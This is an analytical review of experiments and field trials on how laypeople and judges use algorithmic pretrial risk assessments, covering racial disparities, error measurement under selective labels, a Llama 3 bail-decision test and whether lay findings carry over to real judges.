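Advice improved people's scores and reduced false positives, though only 24% of the people who saw it scored higher than the tool. Green and Chen do not report false negatives, so some of the fall in false positives may have come from people rating fewer defendants above 50%. Answering 30% for every defendant would have scored 0.791, slightly more than people with advice did.

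The gain in score was almost the same for both races, with advice closing 58.7% of the gap between people and the tool for Black defendants and 59.7% for white defendants. But people with advice had a false positive rate of 18.3% for Black defendants and 9.0% for white defendants. Differences in recorded risk could account for part of this difference, since the Black defendants in the sample had more prior arrests and broke their release terms somewhat more often (31.4% compared with 27.4%).

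Green and Chen calculated how much the tool influenced predictions for each defendant. Their measure works like the usual measure of reliance, but compares the average predictions of people with and without advice instead of one person's first and final answers. An influence of 0.6 means that advice moved the average 60% of the way to the tool's estimate. Green and Chen left out 112 defendants for whom the tool's estimate was less than five points from the average unaided prediction, because dividing by such small gaps gives unstable results.

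| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Influence when the tool's estimate was lower than people's | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Average change in predictions | −14 points | −14 points |
| Influence when the tool's estimate was higher than people's | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Average change in predictions | +7.5 points | +6.3 points |

In Green and Chen's experiment, the tool's advice lowered predictions equally for Black and white defendants when its risk estimate was lower than people's. When its estimate was higher, the advice raised predictions for both groups, but its influence was 25.9% stronger for Black defendants (*p* = .02), and predictions about them rose by 1.2 percentage points more. Green and Chen conclude that using the tool led to higher predictions about Black defendants and lower predictions about white defendants, which is true only in a relative sense.

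Green and Chen also measured how participants' predictions differed from the tool's estimates. Participants gave exactly the tool's figure in 40.8% of predictions for each race. For Black defendants, they went higher in 30.0% of predictions and lower in 29.2%, compared with 22.0% higher and 37.2% lower for white defendants.

### Bias in the score and bias in the reader

A biased tool could also produce unequal predictions, even if people used it the same way for everyone. Green and Chen give two reasons to think this does not explain their result. First, the tool was well calibrated for both races, so at each score from 10% to 60%, Black and white defendants broke their release terms about equally often. Second, the influence measure compares predictions about the same defendants with and without advice, and divides the change by the gap between people's predictions and the tool's. When the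 tool's estimate was higher than people's, that gap averaged 11 points for both races.

These checks show that a different average gap did not cause the difference in influence, but not that the score was fair in every sense. Calibration against recorded arrests cannot show whether police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct. In the wider data, the tool had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants (7.0%, compared with 4.6%), even though it was calibrated.

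Readers can also treat defendants unequally without reacting to race itself. Suppose a tool raises its estimate of a defendant's risk from 20% to 40% because of earlier convictions, and a reader adds 10 points for the same convictions. The reader has counted them twice, which will happen more often in whichever group has more convictions. In Green and Chen's analysis of departures from the tool, race had no significant effect after they accounted for criminal history, age and the charge. In their analysis of the tool's influence in cases where its estimate was higher, both race and prior convictions had significant effects.

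The evidence for a direct effect of race is fairly weak. The difference in percentage points was not significant when Green and Chen compared averages for each defendant (*p* = .076). It was significant when they analyzed each prediction separately (*p* = .003), but predictions by the same person or about the same defendant are not independent. The difference in influence also appeared only among defendants whom the tool rated about 10 points above people's own estimate.

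Most of the further evidence comes from the same researchers. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen report racial bias in how people used the tool in every presentation format they tested. This supports the earlier finding, but the experiment used the same source of records and recruitment platform. They later wrote that asking people for a first answer before showing them the advice modestly improved both accuracy and fairness.

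Some field evidence also suggests that judges use machine advice differently depending on a defendant's race. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023) cites studies in which judges more often favoured white defendants when overriding a tool. Imai and colleagues examined the fairness of a judge's decisions in their randomised trial.

### From a prediction to a decision

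In the 2019 study of people with jury experience, participants changed which mistakes they made when the bonuses changed what each mistake cost them. Advice might have a similar effect even if the costs stay the same, by making risk seem more important than the other things a judge has to consider.

In a bail decision, the judge estimates the defendant's risk and then decides whether that risk justifies detention. An experiment that asks participants only for predictions measures their risk estimates, but not how likely they would be to detain someone at a given perceived risk. Advice could make participants' predictions more accurate and also make them much more willing to jail people at the same level of risk, but the researchers would see only the better predictions.

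An experiment that asks only for decisions cannot show why advice changed them. If advice raises the share of people who would detain a defendant from 40% to 50%, it may have raised their estimate of the risk or lowered the risk they will accept. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, point out that earlier sentencing experiments with 83 law students and 340 judges could not distinguish these explanations.

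Their own experiment used 2,140 workers on Mechanical Turk. They assigned 1,040 to pretrial cases and 1,100 to applications for government home improvement loans, where officials weigh the risk of default against the aim of helping people on low incomes. Within each setting, they randomly chose who saw a tool's risk estimate. They also randomly assigned about a quarter of participants to predict the risk for 40 cases and the rest to make yes-or-no decisions on 30. Everyone earned $3, and those making predictions could earn up to $1 more for accuracy.

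Green and Chen used separate people for the two tasks because asking for a risk estimate could itself make someone think more about risk. They took the average prediction about each defendant as the risk that decision-makers perceived, using predictions made with advice for decisions made with advice, and likewise for those made without it. They then fitted a logistic regression to the decisions. For pretrial cases, with *p* measured in units of 10 percentage points, the results were:

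log-odds of detention without advice = −2.74 + 0.60*p*

log-odds of detention with advice = −3.88 + 0.87*p*

If advice had changed only people's predictions, the two equations would be the same. The steeper slope means detention depended more strongly on perceived risk when people saw the tool. The lines cross at a risk of about 42%, so people with advice detained fewer defendants below that level and more above it. The table shows the rates from Green and Chen's models.

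| Perceived risk | Detained, without advice | Detained, with advice | Loan refused, without advice | Loan refused, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 61.1% | 23.9% | 45.8% |
| 70% | 81.0% | 89.8% | 50.8% | 75.3% |

With loans, people who saw the tool were more cautious at every level of risk. The tool lowered the average perceived risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3%, but the share of applications refused hardly changed (22.1% without the tool, 23.1% with it). An experiment that collected only predictions would have shown the large fall in perceived risk, but not that refusals stayed about the same.

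### What the 1.9% figure measures

Green and Chen report that the change in how people weighed risk increased the racial disparity in pretrial detention by 1.9%. This figure is the percentage-point difference between two simulated disparities. It does not mean that participants detained 1.9% more Black defendants.

Green and Chen fitted models of people's predictions and decisions, then applied them to 4,375 other defendants. In one simulation, the tool changed only people's predictions, and they turned those predictions into decisions as they would have without advice. The detention rate was 5.6 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. In another, the tool changed both steps, and the gap was 7.5 points, which is 1.9 points, or about a third, larger.

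The change in decisions lowered detention by 3.0 points for Black defendants and 4.9 points for white defendants, which widened the racial gap. If detention counts as a prediction that someone will break their release terms, the change also raised accuracy from 57.7% to 60.4% and lowered the false positive rate from 27.4% to 24.2%.

This can happen even if defendants with the same perceived risk are treated the same. In an invented example, every defendant has a perceived risk of either 30% or 60%, and 40 of 100 Black defendants and 20 of 100 white defendants are at the higher level. With the modelled detention rates, advice lowers the number of Black defendants detained from about 44.9 to 44.6 and the number of white defendants detained from 36.5 to 33.2. The gap grows from 8.4 to 11.4 people because more of the white defendants are at the lower level, where advice reduces detention.

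The change in participants' actual decisions is less certain. In Green and Chen's averages, detention fell from 47.7% to 45.5% for Black defendants and from 38.7% to 35.9% for white defendants, which widens the gap from 9.0 to 9.6 points. However, they report that the gap rose from 8.8 to 10.4 points. They report no test of whether the two reductions differed.

The simulated difference has a *p*-value below .001, but this comes from comparing 1,000 runs of the same fitted models. It shows that the difference is not an accident of the simulation, without accounting for the uncertainty in models based on one group of participants and 300 defendants. It therefore overstates how well the 1.9 points would hold up in a new experiment.

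### Other reasons for a steeper slope

Participants who saw the tool may have given risk more weight because they were more confident in their estimates, not because they cared more about avoiding risk. Green and Chen reply that advice did not significantly change participants' reported confidence. They also argue that confidence cannot explain the loan results, where refusals rose even when perceived risk was very low. That is a good argument about loans, but the pretrial results fit the pattern that greater confidence would produce.

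Advice could also make the slope steeper by reducing disagreement between people. Suppose every participant detains a defendant if their own estimate of risk is above 50%. For a defendant with an average estimate of 60%, individual estimates might have a standard deviation of 22 points without advice and 15 points with it. If the estimates are normally distributed, about 68% of people would detain the defendant without advice and 75% with it. For a defendant with an average estimate of 30% and the same standard deviations, the shares would be 18% and 9%. The detention rate rises more steeply with average risk when people have advice, although nobody has changed the level of risk they will accept.

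Showing everyone the same number probably brings their estimates closer together. In *Disparate Interactions*, people with advice gave exactly the tool's figure two times in five. This convergence could explain the pretrial results, and Green and Chen's design cannot rule it out because it uses an average in place of each decision-maker's own estimate. Like confidence, it does not fit the loan results, where advice increased refusals at low risk too.

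People who make decisions may not have the same risk in mind as people who make predictions. Someone deciding on a loan without advice may never think of a percentage. If they vaguely regard most applicants as safe, seeing "20%" could make an applicant look riskier, even though the people asked for a percentage had guessed 38%. Green and Chen consider it implausible that advice would move the two groups' estimates in opposite directions, but they did not directly measure what decision-makers thought the risk was.

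The pretrial responses appear repeatable. Green and Chen ran a similar trial in December 2019 and repeated it in May 2020 to check whether the pandemic had affected people's answers. The first trial recruited 240 people and the second 250, and both used the same 100 defendants. Average detention rates for each defendant had a correlation of 0.97 between the trials, and the relationship between risk and decisions did not differ significantly. This makes it less likely that the finding was a chance result from one group of participants, but it does not test the finding on new defendants or rule out the other explanations.

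### Liberty and the weight of risk

How much risk justifies detention is partly a question of values, because judges must weigh safety against the presumption of release and the harm that detention does. A detained defendant can lose a job or find it harder to prepare a defence. A tool that changes how judges weigh these considerations changes bail policy, even if the court introduced it only to improve their predictions.

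Such a change is not necessarily bad. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that tools could make judges' decisions more consistent. A court that wants to jail fewer low-risk defendants might welcome the stronger link between perceived risk and detention in Green and Chen's experiment. But more defendants with a high perceived risk would be jailed, and the racial gap might grow even as overall detention fell.

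Green and Chen object that such a change could happen without public debate or anyone noticing. When they asked decision-makers afterwards how a judge should balance priorities such as freedom and preventing crime, those who had seen the tool gave much the same answers as those who had not. Those who had seen it also expressed less support for basing decisions on risk, although their own decisions had followed risk more closely. A court could therefore miss the change if it relied on judges' own accounts of how they use a score. To detect it, the court would need to compare judges' decisions with and without the score at similar levels of perceived risk.

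## What happened when advice was randomised for real judges?

Two field trials gave judges the PSA in a random half of cases. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the PSA had no detectable effect on how often one judge's bail decisions turned out to be wrong. In Utah, judges released more people without cash bail when they saw it. Whether that was an improvement depends largely on how harmful one thinks cash bail is.

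Few trials have randomised advice for real judges. In *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues know of only one earlier randomised trial of a risk tool at the bail stage, from the early 1960s. The share of defendants released without paying rose from 14% to 60%, with no significant change in missed court dates. But the programme also reminded defendants of their hearings by phone, so nobody can tell how much the tool itself contributed. A recent trial in Pakistan involved far more judges (1,559), but it measured their case output and the quality of their writing, not whether they predicted anything more accurately.

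### The Dane County trial

At the first hearing in Dane County, the judge usually chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires only a signed promise to return to court. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and the judge received the PSA printout only when the number was even. Prosecutors could not choose which group a case went into, because only the clerk knew the next number.

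The judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest with or without the printout, and the lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job, family or record. The judge therefore had much more information beyond the tool's inputs than people in a vignette experiment do.

The trial enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The published results cover 1,891 of them, about 40% of the total, with outcomes over 12 months. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) describes these results as an illustration of its method, not the final analysis of the trial.

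Counts published by Imai and colleagues show that the judge required cash bail almost equally often without the PSA (238 of 943 cases, or 25.2%) and with it (243 of 948, or 25.6%). The judge departed from the PSA's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, usually with a more lenient decision.

Ben-Michael and colleagues report that the judge agreed with the PSA's recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when the printout was in the file (standard error 2.0, 95% range about 1.7 to 9.5). The share of cash bail decisions hardly changed, so the PSA seems to have shifted some defendants from signature bonds to cash bail and a similar number the other way.

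Imai and colleagues saw hints that the PSA affected decisions about women and men differently. The share of women who received a signature bond was 83.8% with the PSA and 79.1% without it, while the share of men was 71.8% with it and 73.6% without. Neither difference is distinguishable from chance. They found little effect on racial differences in the judge's decisions.

### Measuring errors that nobody can see

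Ben-Michael and colleagues count errors by comparing each decision with what the defendant would have done if given a signature bond. When the outcome is new crime, a false negative is a signature bond for a defendant who then commits a new crime, and a false positive is cash bail for a defendant who would not have committed one if given a signature bond.

The court can observe every false negative, because those defendants received signature bonds, but it cannot observe any false positives, because nobody knows how a defendant given cash bail would have behaved without it. This problem, known as selective labels, seems to make the comparison impossible.

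Randomisation solves it. Chance decided which cases came with the PSA, so the share of defendants who would not offend on a signature bond should be the same in both groups, apart from random variation. Each of these defendants receives either a signature bond, which is a correct release, or cash bail, which is a false positive. In each group, therefore:

false positives + correct releases = share who would not offend

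The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so any rise in correct releases must come with an equal fall in false positives:

change in false positives = −(change in correct releases)

The court can observe correct releases, in which a defendant receives a signature bond and commits no new crime. These made up 52.4% of cases without the PSA (494 of 943) and 53.1% with it (503 of 948). This 0.7-percentage-point rise implies an estimated fall of the same size in false positives.

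The unknown share drops out of the calculation. If 60% of defendants would not have offended, false positives fell from 7.6% of cases to 6.9%. If 70% would not have, they fell from 17.6% to 16.9%. (These are shares of all cases, whereas a false positive rate is a share of the people who would not offend.)

The method measures the change in errors but not how many errors the judge made. The judge's accuracy without the PSA could be anywhere from 52%, if every cash bail decision was a false positive, to 78%, if none was. The trial therefore gives no single accuracy figure for judges to compare with the 62% for laypeople.

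The calculation also requires the PSA to affect defendants' behaviour only through the judge's decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues call the design single-blind, meaning that defendants do not know whether the judge has seen a PSA. If judges announced high scores in court and defendants became more careful as a result, the two groups would no longer have the same share of people who would not offend.

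Reducing the decision to cash bail or a signature bond could also bias the result, because the analysis ignores conditions such as monitoring that the judge could attach to a signature bond. If the PSA led the judge to order monitoring more often, and monitoring prevented some crimes, correct releases would rise even if the choice between cash and signature bonds had not changed. The formula would then wrongly show a fall in false positives.

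### How much the Dane County result rules out

False negatives for new crime fell from 211 of 943 cases (22.4%) to 202 of 948 (21.3%). Together with the estimated fall in false positives, this reduced errors by 1.7 percentage points. The same calculation works for the other two outcomes the PSA predicts. The table uses counts from Imai and colleagues and shows changes in percentage points, so negative numbers mean fewer errors with the PSA.

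| Outcome | False negatives | False positives | All errors | 95% range for all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.8 | −6.6 to +8.1 |
| New crime | −1.1 | −0.7 | −1.7 | −9.0 to +5.5 |
| New violent crime | +0.8 | +1.2 | +2.0 | −3.0 to +7.0 |

All three ranges include zero. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a slightly updated version of the data and adjusted for the defendants' characteristics. They too found no significant effect on new crime, either overall or within the separate groups of men, women, white defendants and non-white defendants.

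Ben-Michael and colleagues are generous in describing their estimates as relatively precise. In the supporting information, they report a standard error of 3.6 points for the change in errors. They calculate that a trial with 2,000 cases would have only a 30% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points and an 82% chance of detecting one of 10.

An effect of 10 points was unlikely because the judge's agreement with the PSA rose by only 5.6 points. If the recommendation was right in 68% of those extra agreements, errors would fall by about 2 points, and even if it was right in all of them, errors would fall by only 5.6. The trial would have needed about 98,000 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.4-point gain, which was the improvement in the 2019 experiment on people with jury experience.

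The Dane County result is therefore compatible with no effect, a modest benefit or modest harm. It is evidence that giving a judge the PSA does not greatly reduce mistakes, at least for this judge and over the first year.

The researchers also found no significant evidence that the judge overrode the PSA in the right cases, either when it recommended cash bail or when it recommended a signature bond. These comparisons split an already small sample, so they would probably miss a moderate ability to spot the tool's mistakes. The result resembles that of the 2019 study, in which lay participants were poor at telling right advice from wrong.

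A change in the judge's tolerance for risk could also have affected the number of errors, but this is less of a concern in Dane County because the judge imposed cash bail about equally often with and without the PSA.

### If the PSA had decided alone

Staff calculated the PSA's recommendation for every case in the trial, although no defendant had bail set by the PSA alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues used these recommendations to estimate how many errors the court would have made by always following them. They could only estimate a range, because some of the necessary outcomes are missing.

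An invented example shows how the range arises. Suppose the judge and the PSA disagree about 30 of 100 defendants. The PSA recommends cash bail for 20 of them, but the judge gives them signature bonds, and 6 of those 20 commit a new crime. Following the PSA would have avoided those 6 false negatives and added 14 false positives. For the other 10, the PSA recommends a signature bond but the judge sets cash bail, so nobody knows how many would have committed a new crime on a signature bond.

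If none of those 10 would have offended, the judge made 10 false positives and the PSA was right each time. If all 10 would have offended, the judge was right and the PSA would have made 10 false negatives. Across the 30 disagreements, the PSA therefore makes between 4 and 14 more false positives than the judge. Counting both kinds of error, it makes between 2 fewer and 18 more. In this example, the PSA produces more false positives but might produce slightly fewer errors overall.

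The trial's results follow the same pattern. Following the PSA would have led to substantially more false positives than the judge's decisions did. The differences in false negatives were generally not significant. The researchers could learn a fair amount because the PSA was harsher than the judge in most of their disagreements, and the outcome is known in those cases.

The paper's main conclusion, that replacing the judge with the PSA gives worse classification, depends on how false positives are weighted against false negatives. In the whole sample, the judge was significantly better only if a false positive counted at least 1.78 times as much as a false negative. With equal weights, the comparison was inconclusive, although the PSA's overall error rate was significantly higher among non-white defendants. The PSA was not significantly better at any weighting the researchers tried, up to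 100 to 1 in either direction.

Many people would accept a ratio above 1.78, since a false positive can mean jail for someone who would have done nothing wrong. But Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge also did worse than a rule of never setting cash bail once a false positive counted roughly twice as much as a false negative. For non-white defendants, the judge did significantly better than the rule only if a false negative counted about 11 times as much as a false positive.

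The PSA's harsh recommendations may also come less from its scores than from the county's policy for turning those scores into recommendations. A policy that recommended cash bail only at higher scores would have produced fewer false positives from the same predictions.

The researchers also looked for a rule for when to show judges the PSA, as Noti and Chen did for laypeople. The best rule they found shows it only when the scores for missed court dates and new crime are relatively high and the PSA also flags a risk of violence. They estimate that this rule would lower the error rate by one percentage point compared with never showing the PSA. That is a small gain for a rule chosen from the same data used to estimate its effect, and it is much smaller than the uncertainty about the PSA's average effect.

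### A language model in the judge's place

The same method can assess any system that can make a recommendation for every case, even one built after the experiment. Ben-Michael and colleagues used it to test Llama 3, an open language model that Meta released in April 2024.

The researchers told the model that it was a judge in Dane County. They instructed it to choose release if the risk of unnecessary incarceration was too high, and cash bail if the risks of a missed court date, new crime or violence were too high. They gave it the facts that go into the PSA and required it to answer 0 or 1, followed by an explanation. They set it to give the same answer whenever it received the same prompt.

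Llama 3 was harsher than the judge. Its decisions would have produced substantially more false positives in the whole sample and in every subgroup, while the differences in false negatives were generally not significant. Ben-Michael and colleagues report in the supporting information that its overall error rate was also higher.

The model had little chance to do better than a formula in this test. It received neither the police officer's account of the arrest nor anything the lawyers said, although reading such material is the main advantage a language model would have over the PSA. The prompt also omitted how often defendants in the county reoffend. Lay participants who knew this base rate still overestimated the risk when few defendants reoffended, so a model without it could easily do the same. A different prompt might have made the model more lenient without making it any better at distinguishing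 higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones.

The result comes from one model, Llama 3, which is now more than two years old and was given one prompt and a short list of facts. It does not show how a current model would perform with the full case file, and neither the Dane County paper nor the later one on Utah tests a newer model as the decision maker.

### The Utah trial

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial, which covered 9,855 cases in four Utah counties (Davis, Morgan, Utah and Weber). A computer randomly assigned each defendant to one of two groups. The judge received the PSA for every arrest of a defendant in the first group and for none in the second. The analysis uses only each person's first arrest during the trial. The paper's description of the trial does not give the number of judges, so it is hard to tell how much the result depends on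 a few of them.

Utah's judges made this first decision without a hearing, so nobody spoke for the defendant or the prosecution. They logged into an online system and read the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, any criminal history they chose to look up and, in half of the cases, the PSA. This made the task closer to a vignette experiment than Dane County's hearings were, though with real consequences. The trial excluded people with out-of-state criminal records that Utah's software could not read.

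The Utah judges were much harsher than the PSA's recommendations, while the Dane County judges were more lenient. The table shows the share of all cases in each group, where "release" means release without cash bail.

| PSA recommendation and judge's decision | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Release recommended, judge released | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Release recommended, judge set cash bail | 52.7% | 46.1% |
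| Release not recommended, judge released | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Release not recommended, judge set cash bail | 29.0% | 30.3% |

Judges released 18.3% of defendants when they did not see the PSA and 23.6% when they did. The increase of 5.3 percentage points has a 95% range of about 3.7 to 6.9, if the cases are independent. Among defendants whom the PSA recommended for release, the share released rose from about 20% to 28%. Judges who saw the recommendation still set cash bail for most of these defendants.

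The judges in Utah disagreed with the PSA in more than half of cases, so they had more decisions they could change to match it than the judge in Dane County did. They also had less other information to weigh against it. Either difference could explain why the PSA changed the overall release rate in one place and not in the other.

Imai and colleagues do not report the change in errors as the Dane County paper defines them, but it can be estimated from their figures on new crime within two years. Correct releases rose by 4.4 points, so false positives fell by the same amount. False negatives rose by 0.8 points, so total errors fell by 3.6 points, with a 95% range of roughly 1.9 to 5.3.

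By that measure, advice clearly helped in Utah, but most of the drop in errors came from greater leniency. Only about one in eight released defendants committed a new crime, so almost any policy that released more people would reduce errors, as long as both kinds of error count equally.

The judges do not seem to have picked out especially safe people for the extra releases. About 16% of the additional people they released committed a new crime, which is close to the rate for all defendants in the group without the PSA. The comparison is rough because the 16% could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 28%, and because the rate for all defendants includes people who had less opportunity to offend because they were in jail.

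For every additional defendant who committed a new crime after release, about five others avoided cash bail and did not commit one. Someone would therefore prefer the decisions made with the PSA if they thought a missed offender was less than about five times as bad as unnecessary cash bail, and the decisions made without it if they thought it was worse than that.

### Asking what cash bail achieves

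This way of counting errors treats cash bail as correct for anyone who would have offended without it, even if it did nothing to stop the crime. *Triage Score* therefore considers what would happen under both decisions. With two decisions and two outcomes, there are four kinds of defendant:

- safe, who would not offend under either decision;
- preventable, who would offend only if released without cash bail;
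- backlash, who would offend only if required to post cash bail;
- hopeless, who would offend under either decision.

If a judge sets cash bail for a safe defendant and a preventable one, neither commits a crime. The two cases look the same in the court's records, but cash bail prevented a crime only in the second. Imai and colleagues let the user assign a loss to cash bail and a loss to a crime under each decision. The user can also add a loss called regret, which applies when the other decision would have led to no crime. Setting cash bail for the safe defendant then counts as worse than setting it for the preventable one.

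Nobody can observe how the same person would behave under both decisions, so this approach needs further assumptions, mainly that defendants with the same recorded information would have behaved alike under the same decision, whether or not they actually received cash bail. That would be hard to believe in Dane County, where the judge saw and heard things that nobody recorded. It is more plausible in Utah, because the researchers obtained the files that the judges read. They used a language model to convert the officers' written accounts into numbers that the analysis could use.

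Even so, matching on the file may not remove every difference. A judge might know an officer's reputation or remember the defendant from an earlier case. The analysis also relies on the language model to capture whatever in the officer's account influenced both the decision and the risk.

Under this approach, whether decisions are better with or without the PSA depends on the weights given to different harms. The more heavily cash bail is weighted, the wider the range of other assumptions under which decisions with the PSA are better. Giving regret a small weight also tends to favour the PSA, because judges without it set more unnecessary cash bail. Larger weights add less, because regret also counts against releasing someone whose crime cash bail would have prevented. For some combinations of weights, the data are insufficient to tell which is better.

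When we include the effects of cash bail, the verdict on the PSA therefore depends on how much weight we give to the crimes that cash bail prevents and to the people who face it when it prevents no crime. A single accuracy figure hides that choice.

### When one case affects the next

Both trials assume that a judge's decision about one defendant does not depend on which other defendants came with a PSA. As Raji and Liu argue, a judge's response to advice may depend on how many cases come with it, and the Dane County test for this dependence could easily have missed it.

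The formula for false positives would still hold even if the judge had learned from other cases. The defendants in the two groups would still be alike on average, so a rise in correct releases would still mean an equal fall in false positives. But the result would be the effect of the PSA on a judge who sees it half of the time, while a county considering the tool wants to know what would happen if the judge saw it every time.

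When Green and Chen asked people to answer before seeing the advice, most of the gain came from what people had learned on earlier cases. If the Dane County judge learned from the PSA in the same way, the judge's decisions in cases without it would also have improved, and the trial would have missed most of the benefit.

The judge could also have learned the wrong lessons from the PSA. If it made the judge harsher towards everyone who had missed a court date, for example, the judge would also be harsher in the cases without a printout, and comparing the two groups would not reveal the effect.

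Both research teams dealt with part of the problem by analysing only first arrests, which avoided cases where the judge might remember a PSA from the same person's previous arrest. The Utah team also kept each defendant in the same group throughout. But neither step prevents a judge from applying what they learned about one defendant to another.

A trial could avoid the problem by randomising judges instead of cases, so that some always see the PSA and others never do. The number of judges would then limit the trial's precision. If judges' error rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a trial with 10 judges in each group would have a standard error of at least 2.2 points, no matter how many cases they decided.

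A trial could also vary the share of cases that carry advice, with some judges seeing the PSA in a quarter of their files and others in three quarters. If advice had a similar effect at both levels, and decisions in the files without it were also similar, dependence would be less of a concern. The Dane County trial could not have done this across judges because it had only one.

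## What can lay experiments show about real judges?

The randomised trials of the PSA covered only one judge in Dane County and the courts of four Utah counties, so most evidence on how people respond to machine advice still comes from laypeople. Whether findings from laypeople apply to judges is a question of external validity, which is how well a finding holds outside the study's conditions.

A difference between lay experiments and real judges' decisions matters only if it changes the effect of advice. Suppose advice raises laypeople's accuracy from 60% to 62% and judges' accuracy from 70% to 72%. An experiment on laypeople would underestimate how accurate judges are, but it would correctly estimate the two-point gain from advice.

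### Why researchers simplify the task

Christoph Engel, who worked on both the 2019 experiment and the later one on warnings, also reviewed experiments on how judges decide. Engel (2022), in *Judicial Decision-Making*, describes experiments as artificial by design. Researchers remove most of the context so that only the change they made can explain the result, but this also makes the task less like a real court.

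An online experiment can use cases with known outcomes and have hundreds of people judge the same defendant. To help explain why people respond to advice as they do, researchers can also make changes that no court would allow. Vaccaro and Waldo gave people COMPAS scores that were three points too high or too low. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues paid some participants to agree with the machine, and Green and Chen separated people's predictions from their decisions.

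Courts sometimes produce a similar test by accident. Engel describes a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of sentencing in Maryland, where mistakes in about 10% of cases gave judges the wrong guideline recommendation. Judges readily went along with recommendations that were too low, especially for violent crimes. When a recommendation was too high, they corrected only part of the error. The judges therefore moved towards a wrong number, as Vaccaro and Waldo's participants did.

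Critics of lay studies object that participants face no consequences, read only a few facts and usually make predictions instead of decisions. *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* defends the use of laypeople, arguing that juries consist of ordinary people and that people judge in daily life whether those around them might be criminals. It accepts that real decisions about recidivism need expert knowledge. This argument is a reason to think that laypeople can do the task, but not that they use advice as a judge would.

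### Who takes the blame for a mistake

A participant who makes a wrong prediction loses at most a small bonus. A judge who releases someone who then commits a serious crime may face public anger or lose an election. But if the judge jails someone who would have behaved well, nobody can find out. McKay (2025) notes in *Who decides?* that this imbalance may push judges to be harsher than they should be.

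Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a change in Kentucky law to study the effect of blame. From March 2011, Kentucky court officers scored each defendant from 0 to 24 using 12 questions. They could tell the judge by phone whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more), but did not give the score itself. In June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for all low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the scoring. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a short reason, such as "flight risk".

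If judges treated the recommendation only as information about risk, it should have made no difference, because they could already learn the risk level. If it also protected them from blame, they should have released more low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. In Albright's model, a judge sets money bail when:

Pr(detention with money bail) × cost of detention < Pr(misconduct after release) × cost of a visible mistake

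Suppose half the defendants with money bail stay in jail, and a judge assigns a penalty of 2 to each detention and 5 to each visible mistake. Money bail then has an expected penalty of 1, so the judge sets it when the risk of misconduct is above 20%. If the recommendation lowers the penalty for a visible mistake to 4, the threshold rises to 25%. Defendants with a risk between 20% and 25% now avoid money bail, although the judge's estimate of their risk has not changed.

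After the law took effect, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose from 31%, by 15 percentage points relative to the trend for high-risk defendants. But the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the increase could have come from judges who had previously ignored it.

To separate the two effects, Albright compared defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. Before the law, those just below the line received lenient bail 6.5 percentage points more often than those just above it. Afterwards, the gap was 12.7 points. The 6.2-point increase would be the effect of the recommendation if judges had always used the risk levels.

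The recommendation is the same for low and moderate risk, so the gap between defendants on either side of that line can be used to estimate how often judges used the risk levels before the law. The gap was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for this, the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail near the line between moderate and high risk by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, an increase of 30% to 40% over the 16% rate just above that line.

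That range does not include the usual statistical uncertainty, which is considerable because the period before the law lasted less than three months. But the law also had a clear effect on defendants with a misdemeanour charge and no risk factors. Judges learned nothing new about these people from a "low risk" label, yet the share who received lenient bail rose about 15 percentage points from 66%.

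The results are strong evidence that the recommendation did more than inform judges about risk, but weaker evidence that it did so by reducing blame. Judges may have respected the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. The law may also have persuaded some judges to value liberty more. Albright supports the blame explanation with some anecdotes. Judges in New York City often said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal over low bail for a man who later committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail did not fit the risk assessment.

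Participants in the 2019 lay experiment likewise relied more on the advice when they earned money for agreeing with it. A judge may also benefit from following an official recommendation, even when it is wrong. But most lay experiments offer no such reward and show a prediction instead of a recommended action, so they leave out what seems to have changed decisions in Kentucky and probably underestimate how much a recommendation can change the number of people a court releases.

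The effect of a recommendation also depends on how free people are to reject it. *Risk Assessment as Policy*, David Hausman's study of immigration detention, reports that US immigration officers almost never overrode a recommendation to detain someone, and suggests that they may lack judges' independence. Lay participants are even freer than judges, since nobody will ask them to justify their answers.

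### What judges do with extra information

A vignette usually gives participants little or no information beyond what the machine has, so they can improve on its advice only by weighing the same facts better. A judge might also have important information that the machine lacks.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether this knowledge helps. They studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who received risk scores and a recommendation in a pretrial report. The report also included facts the tool did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges and the defendant's race, gender and address. In about 10% of cases, a court officer had noted an aggravating factor, usually that the defendant seemed to pose a threat to the community.

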